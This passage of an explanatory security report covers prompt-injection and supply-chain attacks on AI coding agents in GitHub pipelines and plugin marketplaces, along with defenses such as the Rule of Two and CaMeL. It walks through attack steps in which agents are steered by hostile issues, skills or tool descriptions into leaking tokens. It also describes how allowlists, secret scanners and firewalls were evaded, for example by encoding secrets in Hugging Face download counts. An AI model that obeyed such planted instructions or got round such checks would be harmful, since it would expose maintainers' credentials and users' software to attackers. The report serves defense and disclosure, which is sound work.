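The run also needs a key for paid access to the model and usually a GitHub token, which lets it label issues, post comments or change code. An attacker who steals a project's token may be able to carry out a supply chain attack by altering software that thousands of other people install.

### One run, from an issue to a secret

Anthropic uses Claude Code to sort issues in Claude Code's own repository. According to GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese security company, the workflow (the file that tells GitHub what to run) gives the agent a GitHub token and a prompt that includes information from the issue. An attack on a run like this has six steps.

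1. A stranger opens an issue that looks like a bug report but contains instructions for the agent.
2. GitHub starts a temporary machine, called a runner, and gives the workflow its credentials.
3. The harness puts the issue's text into the model's context, next to the maintainers' instructions.
4. The model treats the stranger's instructions as part of its job and requests a tool call. The harness runs it because the tool is on the approved list.
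5. The tool's result contains a secret, for instance because the tool read the environment variables where the runner keeps its credentials.
6. The agent publishes its answer, including the secret, as a comment that anyone can read.

The first four steps are prompt injection. The last two depend on how the maintainers and the vendor set up the run, and blocking either one protects the secret even if the injection has misled the model.

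Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University demonstrated the whole sequence in 2026 and named it "Comment and Control". According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, they got three vendors' agents to return stolen credentials through GitHub, so an attacker would not need their own server. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review ran commands written in the title of a pull request, then listed its own API key and the repository's token among its findings. Google's agent posted its API key in a public comment.

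Claude Code Action checks who started a run, but RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security found a way around the check. In tag mode, the action used GitHub to check whether the account belonged to a person, but agent mode lacked this test. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an attacker could then take over a vulnerable public repository with a single issue. Claude Code Action's own repository used the same workflow, so an attacker could have added malicious code to the action and passed it on to every project that uses it. Anthropic fixed the bypass within four days of RyotaK's report in January and made further changes through the spring.

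### Three rounds of patches for Claude Code

Elad Meged of Novee Security gave the talk at Black Hat. Novee builds AI agents for automated penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Meged tested the agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own repositories. Mynavi News gives the title of Novee's report as *If You Run These Automations, You're Exposed Too* and counts three flaws in Claude Code and one each in Gemini CLI and Codex.

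Meged's first attack used tag mode. Anthropic had pre-approved a few Git commands and written 23 checks for signs of a second command hidden in the same line. But one of Git's ordinary options names a program for Git to start. The checks didn't flag this option, and Git started the program, which exposed every secret in the workflow, including the GitHub token and the Anthropic key. As with the filters that Ashkenazi and Tsukerman studied, the check interpreted the command differently from the program that ran it.

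Anthropic then removed most shell commands from the defaults. Claude Code still ran more than 40 read-only commands without asking, and a second list was supposed to confine such commands to the project folder. The second list was shorter, so a command missing from it could read any file on the runner. Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model, but that a way to steal data with it would be interesting. Meged found a way through a reporting option that copied every tool result, including the secrets, into the run's summary. Anthropic closed that channel.

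Meged's third attack used Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages. The tool normally needs the user's permission to contact an unfamiliar site, but not for about 98 sites that Anthropic has approved, mostly so the agent can read documentation. One of them was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish an AI model and download counts are public. Each fetch counted as a download, so Meged could publish several models and encode a secret in their download counts by having the agent choose which ones to fetch. The agent never contacted a server of his or posted anything.

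As far as Mynavi News reports, Anthropic listed only this last flaw as a CVE, CVE-2026-54316. According to MITRE, it affected versions from 0.2.54 up to but not including 2.1.163, which contains the fix. The flaw was in Claude Code itself, so it also affected developers who used the program on their own machines. In its advisory, a copy of which is at GitLab, Anthropic credits Novee and says that users with automatic updates already had the fix.

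In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged says the fixes weren't lazy and each closed the hole he had reported, but each also helped him find the next one: "The patch itself would tell us where the boundary had moved." He thinks paying a bounty for each bypass lets a vendor treat them as isolated bugs. Utevsky makes a similar complaint about Claude Code's project settings, but Meged has better evidence. Anthropic left the unrestricted file reading in place after the second round because the company didn't consider it a security barrier, and the third attack used it again.

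He proposes that the harness check an action again when another component uses the result, rather than relying on an earlier label such as "read-only". Reading a file is fairly safe when only the developer sees the result, but it can leak a password in a pipeline that publishes its results.

### Secrets hidden from one process

Google had tried to keep its credentials away from the agent. In its pipeline, a parent process held the GitHub token and the Gemini key and started a child process without them. The agent's commands ran in the child, where a simple search for secrets found nothing. But both processes ran on one machine without isolation between them, so the child could read the credentials from the parent.

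A list of permitted commands should have prevented this, since it allowed only two harmless ones. According to the notes on Meged's talk, Gemini CLI checked the list when it registered the tool but didn't check the commands that later ran. Pillar reported the same weakness, which SecurityWeek's *Gemini CLI Vulnerability Could Have Led to Code Execution, Supply Chain Attack* describes as Gemini CLI ignoring the list when it was set to approve every call.

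Google used this setup to sort new issues in the Gemini CLI repository, which has more than 100,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark. A stranger could therefore have stolen the pipeline's secrets and changed Gemini CLI's code by opening one issue. Google had already fixed a similar problem there. In December 2025, the security company Aikido reported, under the name PromptPwnd, that text in issues and pull requests could take over agents in pipelines. Google patched the problem in the Gemini CLI repository within four days, according to Aikido's account, which The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks* summarizes.

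GitHub made the same mistake in its Copilot agent, which removed sensitive variables from the commands it ran but left a full copy in the process that started them. Guan's attack could read that copy. Guan got past GitHub's scanner for secrets in outgoing text by encoding the stolen tokens, and past its network firewall by having the agent save them to the repository, which the agent was allowed to do. GitHub first called the problem a known architectural limitation, then reopened the report and paid him $500.

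Microsoft's threat researchers found a related gap in Claude Code Action that Microsoft (2026) warned could expose a workflow's secrets. According to a secondary account, trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, Claude Code sandboxed its tool for running commands but not its tool for reading files, which could still open the environment variables. The account lists version 2.1.128 as the fix.

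In all these products, the vendor removed secrets from the place where it expected the agent to look. A stronger design keeps secrets off the machine where the agent runs.

### Project settings that nobody accepted

The attacks described so far work only if the model acts on malicious input. A pull request, like a cloned repository, can also contain settings that make the harness start a program regardless of the model's output.

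Until early 2026, Claude Code Action loaded a pull request's files, read the MCP configuration in them and approved every server listed there. Someone with the right permissions had to start the run, for instance by leaving a comment. A maintainer who asked Claude to review a stranger's code could therefore have run the stranger's program, with access to all the workflow's secrets, before the review began. Tenable reported the flaw to Anthropic on February 12. It lists 1.0.78 as the first fixed version of the action, while NVD's entry for *CVE-2026-47751* lists 1.0.74.

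In the TrustFall attack, a project approves its own servers. On a developer's machine, the developer can refuse only at the trust dialog. The attack also works in a build pipeline, which skips that dialog, so the attacker doesn't have to get anyone to click or mislead the model.

Anthropic holds that the dialog is the security boundary. If so, a run without a dialog has no boundary, and the repository's owner has to create one by choosing which branches the agent may process. It is reasonable to let the agent process a branch that only maintainers can change, but not a stranger's pull request, unless the harness ignores the settings in it.

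Gemini CLI had a similar gap because it automatically trusted the folder it was in when it ran without a person at the terminal. Google warns in its advisory, which Mondoo reproduces, that environment variables from a hostile project could then lead to remote code execution. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) dates the advisory April 24 and rates its severity 10.0. The advisory covers both this automatic trust and the unenforced command list, and Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists it as CVE-2026-12537.

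Google now requires pipelines to mark a folder as trusted before Gemini CLI loads the folder's settings. Until someone updates them, pipelines that relied on automatic trust can't load their project settings. Meged prefers this response to Anthropic's because Google described it as a change to the trust model, which acknowledges a design flaw. He is right that a new default protects more than a patch for one command does. But the default addresses only part of what he found, because a pipeline with a trusted folder still has to read issues written by strangers.

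### Instructions left for the next run

OpenAI's pipeline, a workflow on its repository that ran Codex twice to find duplicate issues, came closest to a careful design. The first run had strict instructions and no tools, and it read the issue and classified it. An ordinary program then checked the classification. Only the second run had a GitHub token, which it used to apply the label. The attack on this pipeline used a folder.

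Both runs used the same copy of the project. Despite its restrictions, the first run could write to AGENTS.md, the file from which Codex reads its project instructions. A stranger could write an issue that made the first run add new instructions to that file while still returning a valid classification. The program between the two runs checked only the classification, so the second run loaded the stranger's instructions as its own and had the token needed to act on them.

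Codex's sandbox already protected some files for this reason, including Git's hooks (programs that Git runs automatically), but it did not protect AGENTS.md. OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the project and made the sandbox read-only. According to the notes on the talk, it also added AGENTS.md to the protected files. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, mentions no such change to the product and reports instead that OpenAI documented the file as untrusted input. If OpenAI changed only its own repository and documentation, other companies with a similar two-stage workflow have to make the repair themselves.

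Novee's title overstates how widely the Codex attack applies. The attack depended on a workflow that OpenAI had written for itself, whereas Anthropic's flaws were in defaults that every user of tag mode received. Meged's Codex demonstration also achieved less, since it ended with control over the second run's instructions, while his attack on Anthropic obtained credentials.

### One confirmed attack among many demonstrations

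Researchers carried out all of these attacks so that they could report them. Aikido found that at least five Fortune 500 companies had pipelines exposed to PromptPwnd, but that doesn't mean anyone had broken into them.

Criminals compromised Cline, an open-source coding agent whose maintainers used Claude to sort issues. In February 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan published *Clinejection*, which explains how an attacker could use the issue-sorting agent to get the credentials for publishing Cline. The agent's workflow didn't hold those credentials, but GitHub lets workflows save downloaded files in a shared cache so that later runs start faster. A misled agent could put altered files in the cache. The workflow that published Cline every night would then load them and run the attacker's code with its own credentials. The credentials for these nightly test versions were separate from those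 for the main product but gave the same access. Khan had tried several times to reach the maintainers, who fixed the problem only after he went public.

The same month, an attacker used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline, with an unauthorized agent inside, on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to trackr.live, which cites The Hacker News and RyotaK, the token was stolen through a compromised Claude workflow, and the version stayed up for about eight hours. The documented harm is limited to the stolen token and the malicious release, since the length of exposure doesn't establish how many people installed it or what they lost.

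Severity scores don't indicate which of the other flaws would have done as much damage. Each flaw in the table could have exposed a pipeline's secrets to an outsider. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) and OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026) give scores for two of them, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) adds a draft score for the first.

| Flaw | Score | CVSS version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, CVE-2026-12537 | 10.0 | 3.1 | OSV |
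| Pull-request titles in Claude Code Security Review | 9.4 | Not given | Techzine |
| RyotaK's bypass in Claude Code Action | 7.8 | 4.0 | The Hacker News |
| Download counts, CVE-2026-54316 | 6.0 | 4.0 | OSV |
| Download counts, CVE-2026-54316 | 5.3 (draft) | 3.1 | Red Hat |
| MCP servers in a pull request, CVE-2026-47751 | 5.3 | 4.0 | OSV |

The 6.0 score includes the loss of confidential data but no damage to other systems, although a stolen GitHub token is mainly useful for changing another system. Red Hat based its 5.3 on the assumption that a user has to act. No user action is needed in a pipeline that starts on every new issue, and correcting that one rating raises the score to 5.9. Google's 10.0 is appropriate for its own repository, where a stranger's issue started the run, but is too high for someone who runs Gemini CLI at her desk and reads its prompts.

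### Keeping the agent away from credentials

The simplest remedy is for a workflow's owner to limit what its GitHub token permits. An agent that only reads code and issues doesn't need permission to change them, and an attacker who steals a read-only token for a public repository gains little. But an agent with a read-only token can't post comments or apply labels.

A pipeline can split the work into two jobs. The first job runs the agent on the stranger's text without a token that can change anything, and it returns an answer in a fixed form, such as one label from a list. The second job has the token, checks that the answer is on the list and applies it. An ordinary script can do the second job, and it isn't vulnerable to prompt injection as an agent is. OpenAI's original workflow failed partly because its second stage was another agent.

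Separate jobs protect the credentials only if they share nothing that the first job can change. OpenAI's jobs shared a folder, and Cline's shared a cache. Underhill recommends that stages not share a writable workspace and that maintainers treat files from earlier stages as untrusted. Meged advises teams to trace everything the agent can influence to the next place that uses it, which would have revealed both the folder and the cache.

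Pipeline runs that outsiders can start should have no access to secrets. GitHub already applies this rule to ordinary pull requests from forks, because they may change the code that the pipeline runs. It gives secrets to runs started by an issue, which was reasonable when an issue was only text and the maintainers' own code decided what to do with it. Once an agent reads the issue, a stranger's text can influence what the pipeline executes, so the rule needs to cover those runs too.

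Requiring a maintainer to start each run is a weaker substitute. In Guan's attack on Copilot, a person assigned the issue to the agent, but the instructions were in a part of the text that GitHub doesn't display.

An agent also needs access to a model, so a key for that usually remains in the pipeline. The owner can limit the damage from a stolen key by using one with a low spending limit. With Anthropic's models, the key should also belong to a workspace that contains no other files, since Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that one key gives access to everything a team has stored in its workspace. A proxy on another machine could add the key to each request, so the runner would never hold it.

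GitHub published plans in March 2026 for secrets with a narrower scope and a firewall for outgoing traffic from its runners. Such a firewall would stop an agent from sending a token to an unknown server, but it would not have stopped Meged's third attack if the firewall's owner had approved Hugging Face, as Anthropic did.

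## Installed plugins, skills and tool servers

A plugin stays on the user's machine, and its parts can load in every later session, whereas a hostile issue affects one pipeline run and a hostile repository mainly affects work in its own folder. Users choose plugins themselves, usually from a catalog called a marketplace, so Anthropic's argument that the user made the decision is stronger here than in the calendar attack. But they choose a plugin by its name and description, and the author can change its code after they install it.

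### What one installation adds

According to GitHub's reference for Copilot CLI, a plugin is a bundle that can contain skills, MCP servers, hooks, custom agents, commands, rules and language servers (background programs that analyze code). A skill is a folder with an instruction file, SKILL.md, and often some scripts. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), the agent loads a skill in stages, so only the part it needs takes up space in the model's context.

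Each part can do harm by running code, by steering the model with text, or both.

| Part | Code that runs | Text that reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | A command, at a set moment | Usually none |
| Local MCP server | A program that the harness starts | Descriptions of its tools, and their results |
| Skill | Scripts, when the agent runs them | Its name, description and instructions |

*MalSkillBench* (2026) points out that hostile text in a skill's description can make the model pick that skill over others before it reads the skill's instructions. Most research on skills has studied hostile instructions, with less attention to the scripts.

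As with desktop extensions, no part of a Claude Code plugin runs in a sandbox, according to Red Hat (2026). A skill can call a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server. The user agreed only to the installation, not to each of these steps.

In August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Cursor's maker Anysphere published a shared format, Agent Plugins 1.0, according to *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026). The format covers skills and MCP servers, but hooks remain specific to each product. Plugin authors, including malicious ones, can now write one package for several agents.

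According to the same article, Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 hostile skill files. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time in Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% of the time in Qwen Code, another coding agent. Agents are meant to follow skill files, like the rules files that Liu and colleagues tested, so these rates are weak evidence of how well models resist attacks from a stranger's web page.

### Tool poisoning

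When an MCP server starts, it sends the harness a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The harness passes the descriptions to the model, but the user may see only the names. Tool poisoning is an attack that hides instructions for the model in a tool's description.

The security company Invariant Labs named the attack in April 2025 and demonstrated it in Cursor with a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read the user's private login key and pass it to the tool as an extra input. Cursor displayed an approval prompt before the call, but the prompt didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see that the call would also send her key.

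The attack can work even if the model never calls the poisoned tool. All the tool descriptions share one context, so a malicious server's text can change how the model uses a legitimate server's tools, for example by making it send every email to a different address. A server can also change its descriptions after the user has approved it.

The harness can at least show the whole description and inputs instead of hiding some of the text, and it can ask the user again when a description changes. Asking again is probably more useful, because few users will read several pages of descriptions.

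### Three attacks in the summer of 2025

In July 2025, an attacker used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to change the source code of AWS's Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code. The change, which AWS released in version 1.84.0, added a prompt instructing the coding agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS said that a syntax error kept the code from running and that no customer lost anything. Users had installed the extension nearly a million times, so the release could have done serious damage without that error.

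The attack on Nx, a popular set of tools for building JavaScript projects, did cause harm. On August 26, 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing token to release altered versions of Nx on npm, where they stayed up for about five hours. The installation script in these versions looked for coding agents on the machine. If it found Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q, it started the agent with approval prompts turned off and told it to list files likely to contain passwords, keys or cryptocurrency wallets.

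The script then uploaded what it had collected to public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets there. Attackers later used stolen tokens to make thousands of private repositories public. Wiz reported that the agents' safeguards sometimes blocked the search. The attackers already had code running on the machine and could have searched it without an agent, so the agents only made the theft easier.

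The third case involved postmark-mcp, an MCP server on npm that let an agent send email through the mail service Postmark, although Postmark had not made it. Its first 15 versions were harmless. Version 1.0.16, released in September 2025, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the package's author. Koi, which discovered the change, estimated that about 300 organizations were affected, but it based that number on downloads and an assumption about how many people used the package.

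When an agent asked the postmark-mcp server to send an email, the server sent it and also sent a copy to the attacker, with no prompt injection involved. A careful review of version 1.0.15 would have found nothing wrong, but a review protects users only if they keep running the reviewed version.

### What a pinned version promises

Git identifies each saved version of a project, called a commit, by a 40-character hash computed from its contents, so changing the contents changes the hash. A marketplace can review one commit and pin the plugin to it by recording the hash in the catalog. GitHub's reference describes pinned installs as "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves", meaning the plugin's author can't change what users get by rewriting the project's history or moving the labels that point to its commits.

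Plugin catalog entries can include a pin, but it is optional. Red Hat describes Claude Code plugins as having no version pinning and no hash, which can be true only of entries without a pin. *Plugin4Shell*, published on September 17, 2026 by AIR, which sells a vetted marketplace for agent add-ons, showed that in four coding agents a pin did not guarantee which code was installed.

The attack goes as follows.

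1. The attacker publishes a useful plugin, or takes over the repository of an existing one.
2. The marketplace reviews a harmless version and pins its hash.
3. The attacker creates a branch, a named line of development, and gives it the pinned hash as its name. He puts different code in it and makes it the repository's default branch.
4. The agent downloads the repository and asks Git for the pinned hash. The hash now matches both a commit and a branch, and Git chooses the branch.
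5. The agent installs the attacker's code and reports that it installed the pinned version.

Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot all had this flaw. Gemini CLI downloaded the right commit but then referred to it by the label Git gives to its most recent download. If an attacker gave the default branch the same name, Git would again use the branch instead of the commit.

After Git finished, all four agents should have compared the hash of the code in the folder with the pin and stopped if they differed, but none did. This check would work because an attacker can name a branch anything the host allows but can't in practice write a malicious version whose hash matches the pin. The flaw is in the harness rather than the model, and according to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the fix takes one line of code.

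### Who was exposed

AIR calls the attack zero-click, and the label fits better here than in the calendar attack. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace moves a pin to a newer version, the agent repeats the faulty step, and the attacker's code reaches people who installed the plugin months earlier. After that first install, users don't have to do anything, but the marketplace has to accept an update.

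The branch-name trick works only if the plugin's repository is on a host that permits such names. GitHub rejects them, but Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them. The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline is best read as the number of people using the four products, since most of them would be affected only if they also had a pinned plugin from a host that allows these names.

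ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub pointed to its own ban on such names, and that the researchers objected that Copilot also supports repositories hosted elsewhere. Both are right. GitHub's documentation says that Copilot CLI can install from any Git address, and GitHub's installation guide uses a marketplace on GitLab as an example. But by default, Copilot automatically updates only plugins from awesome-copilot, its built-in marketplace. The submission form for that marketplace, copied at git.cynarski.dev, accepts outside plugins only from public GitHub repositories.

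Copilot users who install plugins only from the built-in marketplace are therefore largely safe from this attack. Those who have added another marketplace may not be, even though GitHub promises them the same protection in its documentation. Adding the check would be a small fix, and GitHub's argument doesn't justify leaving it out of Copilot.

### How the four vendors responded

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), published on October 6, compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages.

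| Agent | First fixed version | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released June 16 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on June 17; the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI listed the new check in its changelog; AIR verified it on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | GitHub pointed to its ban on hash-like branch names |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR on August 4 that the product was deprecated |

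Google advises Gemini CLI users to switch to Antigravity, which has no plugin pinning. Switching avoids this flaw but also loses the protection that pins are meant to provide, unless Antigravity ensures in some other way that users get the reviewed code. People who keep Gemini CLI remain exposed, even if their marketplace accepts only GitHub repositories, because GitHub's ban doesn't cover the label used in that version of the attack.

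Digital Matters found no CVE and no vendor advisory. OpenAI published one line in its changelog, which was more useful than Anthropic's silence. Companies often use CVEs to decide which updates are urgent, so an administrator who relied on them, or on Claude Code's release notes, had no reason to update quickly.

AIR also calls Plugin4Shell "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem." That is true only if the term is limited to flaws in the mechanism that installs add-ons, because the altered Amazon Q extension and the compromise of Cline had already reached users through trusted channels.

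AIR cites two earlier projects to argue that the whole attack is realistic. In one, its own malicious skill spread to more than 26,000 agents. In the other, called SkillJacking, it reports that 925 skills in use "were hijacked" through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. It is unclear from that wording whether criminals or researchers took them over. The projects make the first step of Plugin4Shell plausible, but they don't show that attackers have carried out the whole attack, and Help Net Security's account mentions only AIR's own exploits.

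Even a correctly checked pin establishes only which code the user gets, so a reviewer still has to check who wrote it. On GitHub, a commit from a fork, a copy of a project that someone else can change, can also be reached through the original project's address. unicrons.cloud (2026) showed that pip and Poetry, two tools for installing Python packages, could install a fork's code this way under the original project's name, but did not test agent plugins.

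### Many flagged skills, few confirmed attacks

Estimates of how many skills are dangerous range from well under 1% to nearly half, mainly because researchers count different things.

The broadest counts include vulnerabilities that an attacker may be able to exploit, even if the developer intended no harm. *SkillProbe* cites an audit of 31,132 skills, in which 26.1% had at least one of 14 kinds of vulnerability. Skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have one. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan et al., 2025) examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers. Scanners found ordinary vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%.

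Marketplaces also run scanners that look for malicious skills. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that these scanners flag 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory, and observes that such high shares mean either many malicious skills or many false alarms. A legitimate skill for managing cloud servers may need to read credentials and contact a network address, but a malicious skill could do the same to steal those credentials. *Context Matters* therefore also examines the repository a skill comes from, which can show whether suspicious behavior fits the project's purpose.

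The counts fall sharply when researchers confirm each case. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) processed 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%. *SkillProbe* says the confirmation was based on the skills' behavior. About 80% of the malicious skills combined three or more techniques, and one combined 13. *Technical Report* (2026) scanned an archived copy of ClawHub and manually confirmed 76 malicious skills, including ones that installed malware or stole data.

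| Source | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit cited in *SkillProbe* | 31,132 skills | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
| *Context Matters* | Skills on ClawHub | Flagged by marketplace scanning | 46.8% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 skills | Confirmed malicious | 157 (0.16%) |
| *Technical Report* | Archived copy of ClawHub | Confirmed malicious by hand | 76 |

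Both confirmed counts are minimums. *Technical Report* did not review everything its scanner flagged, for lack of time. But it counted copies of the same skill separately if they appeared under different names or authors, so 76 listings may represent far fewer distinct attacks.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a detector that reads only SKILL.md, so it can miss a hostile script packaged with a harmless-looking SKILL.md. The people who checked its results also worked only from text. They found malicious skills on live marketplaces and reported them before publishing.

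Results also depend on which skills are sampled. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) covers 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp, scanned in July and August 2026. The sample deliberately excludes the most popular skills and unused ones. One publisher supplied 266 of the listings, though the median was one per publisher, so a single careless or hostile publisher could noticeably change a marketplace's rate.

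### ClawHub and the cost of false alarms

ClawHub is an open registry of skills that began as the catalog for OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its user's computer. It let anyone publish to a large audience with little review. In early February 2026, Koi reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had examined there (11.9%) were malicious. Nearly all belonged to one campaign, whose instructions told users to install a supposed prerequisite. On a Mac, this was a program that steals passwords.

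This is a confirmed attack, but Koi counted hostile listings, not victims. Uploading a hundred versions of one skill takes little effort, and *Technical Report* found that attackers often upload many at once. Such a campaign can account for a tenth of a new marketplace's listings one week and almost none after a cleanup.

ClawHub has since added scanning. According to *SkillProbe*, it compares files with known malware through VirusTotal and has a language model analyze the code. Both scans run after publication, so someone may install a skill before they finish.

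The share of skills that the marketplace flags also limits how much a warning can mean. Even if the scanning catches every malicious skill, the share of warnings that are correct can't exceed

malicious share ÷ flagged share

With Koi's 11.9% and the 46.8% from *Context Matters*, at most about one warning in four was correct. With the 0.16% from the larger study, the limit is about one in 290. The numbers come from different dates and samples, so neither result measures ClawHub's accuracy. But in both cases, a user who heeds every warning must give up nearly half the catalog, and most of what she gives up is harmless. She is likely to start ignoring the warnings, just as users are likely to ignore approval prompts that are nearly always harmless.

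### Compared with phone apps and browser extensions

GitHub describes a plugin marketplace as "a bit like an app store". The two are more alike in how users find and install software than in what happens after installation.

| | iPhone apps | Chrome extensions | Agent plugins and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Apple reviews apps and their updates | Google reviews extensions and their updates | Varies: awesome-copilot reviews a fixed version, while ClawHub scans after publication |
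| Proof that the user gets the approved code | A signature that the phone checks | A signature that the browser checks | An optional pin, which four agents failed to check |
| Access | A sandbox, with a prompt for contacts, location and similar data | A sandbox, with the permissions listed at installation | Usually everything the user's account can reach |
| An update that needs more access | A new prompt | Chrome turns the extension off until the user accepts a serious new permission | No comparable step, since the plugin already has full access |

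A signature is a code computed from a file with a secret key. It lets a device check who approved the file and whether anyone has changed it since. Devices run this check on the file they have received, which the four agents failed to check. Signed packages would have stopped Plugin4Shell, but not postmark-mcp, because its own author published the harmful version and could have signed it.

App stores fail too. In December 2024, an attacker tricked an employee of the security company Cyberhaven into granting access to the company's Chrome Web Store account, then published a malicious version of its extension. It passed Google's review and reached users automatically. However, Chrome's sandbox confined the extension to the browser, where it could steal session data but couldn't read login keys from the disk.

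Companies can add some of the missing control themselves. GitHub (2026) announced in May that administrators can define marketplaces for Copilot CLI centrally and have plugins installed automatically. Copilot also doesn't let a repository turn on automatic updates for a marketplace, so a stranger's project can't make that decision for the user. Central installation makes a bad plugin easier to replace, but it also installs that plugin for every employee.

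Permissions like those for phone apps would suit hooks, scripts and local MCP servers, which are ordinary programs that a sandbox can confine. Such permissions would be less effective against a skill's instructions or a tool's description, because text has no access of its own to restrict. An agent that follows the text uses whatever permissions the user has given it for other work.

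## Controls matched to the new trust boundaries

A sandbox can confine a plugin's program but can't restrict its text. The remedies for the other flaws have a similar gap. Software makers already knew how to handle programs that start too early, prompts that name the wrong file and downloads that nobody checks, but they had no ready solution for text that steers a model. Check Point's claim that controls must evolve to match new trust boundaries therefore applies much more to prompt injection than to the harness flaws.

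### Old rules that vendors applied late

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) supports this division. It describes three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's code run before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic fixed each one by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or running the project's configuration. Anthropic now advises other developers to treat the opening of a project "the way you'd treat any inbound request from the internet." Crosley drew the same rule from the advisories, and Visual Studio Code has followed a version of it since 2021.

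The other harness flaws also have familiar remedies. A program should resolve a path to its actual location before it prompts the user or checks a rule. It should also compare downloaded code with the version a reviewer approved, start Git by its full path, and hold only the credentials its job requires.

An old control may need adjusting when an agent uses it. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) that can contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's API, which the product needs to work. An outside report showed that a hostile file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the address, which was approved.

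Anthropic now rejects requests from the virtual machine unless they carry that session's token. The company concludes that approving an address grants access to every function there. Meged exploited the same mistake to leak data through download counts on Hugging Face.

### Withholding one of three capabilities

Agent-specific controls are designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow instructions in untrusted input. Detectors for such instructions have not been enough on their own because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until it passes. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks can bypass defenses tuned to fixed templates.

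*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The attacker needs untrusted content to deliver instructions, private data to steal and an external channel to receive it, so removing any one of the three prevents the theft, and nobody has to estimate how often the model resists malicious instructions.

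The outward channel is especially hard to remove because any web request a tool makes can carry data in its URL, and so can a link that the user clicks. A single tool server may also provide all three capabilities. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues, open private repositories and create pull requests.

He says vendors can't protect users who combine tools from different sources. That is too pessimistic about the harness, which carries out every tool call and could refuse a dangerous combination. But few users could identify those combinations themselves.

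Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to damage as well as theft. It allows an agent no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant that a spam message could hijack. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or work in a test environment without real data, which removes B. It could also send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. An agent can also change configuration partway through its work. It might browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

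Ordinary programming work fits this rule badly. A developer who clones a library and asks for passing tests needs an agent that reads strangers' files and runs commands, usually on a machine that holds her login keys. Meta's example of a coding agent keeps B and C and filters its input by author, which may suit a company's internal code but not an open-source library. When the code comes from strangers, the easiest property to remove is B, by running the agent on a separate machine that holds the project and no credentials.

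Human approval is the weakest way to satisfy the rule. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and Anthropic's study of approval prompts supports this.

The limit also applies to one session at a time. If an agent saves untrusted text in its notes, that text can reach a later session with different capabilities. Schneider's rule, which counts long-term storage as a fourth capability, covers this case better.

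### Planning before reading

Another way to limit the damage is to keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Willison proposed a design with two models in April 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by name, so it can have the program display an email summary without reading it.

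In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented CaMeL, a system that builds on this design and repairs a flaw in it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the flaw with a request to send Bob a document he asked for at a meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address, and a hostile sentence in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The program then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

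CaMeL handles such a request in five steps.

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
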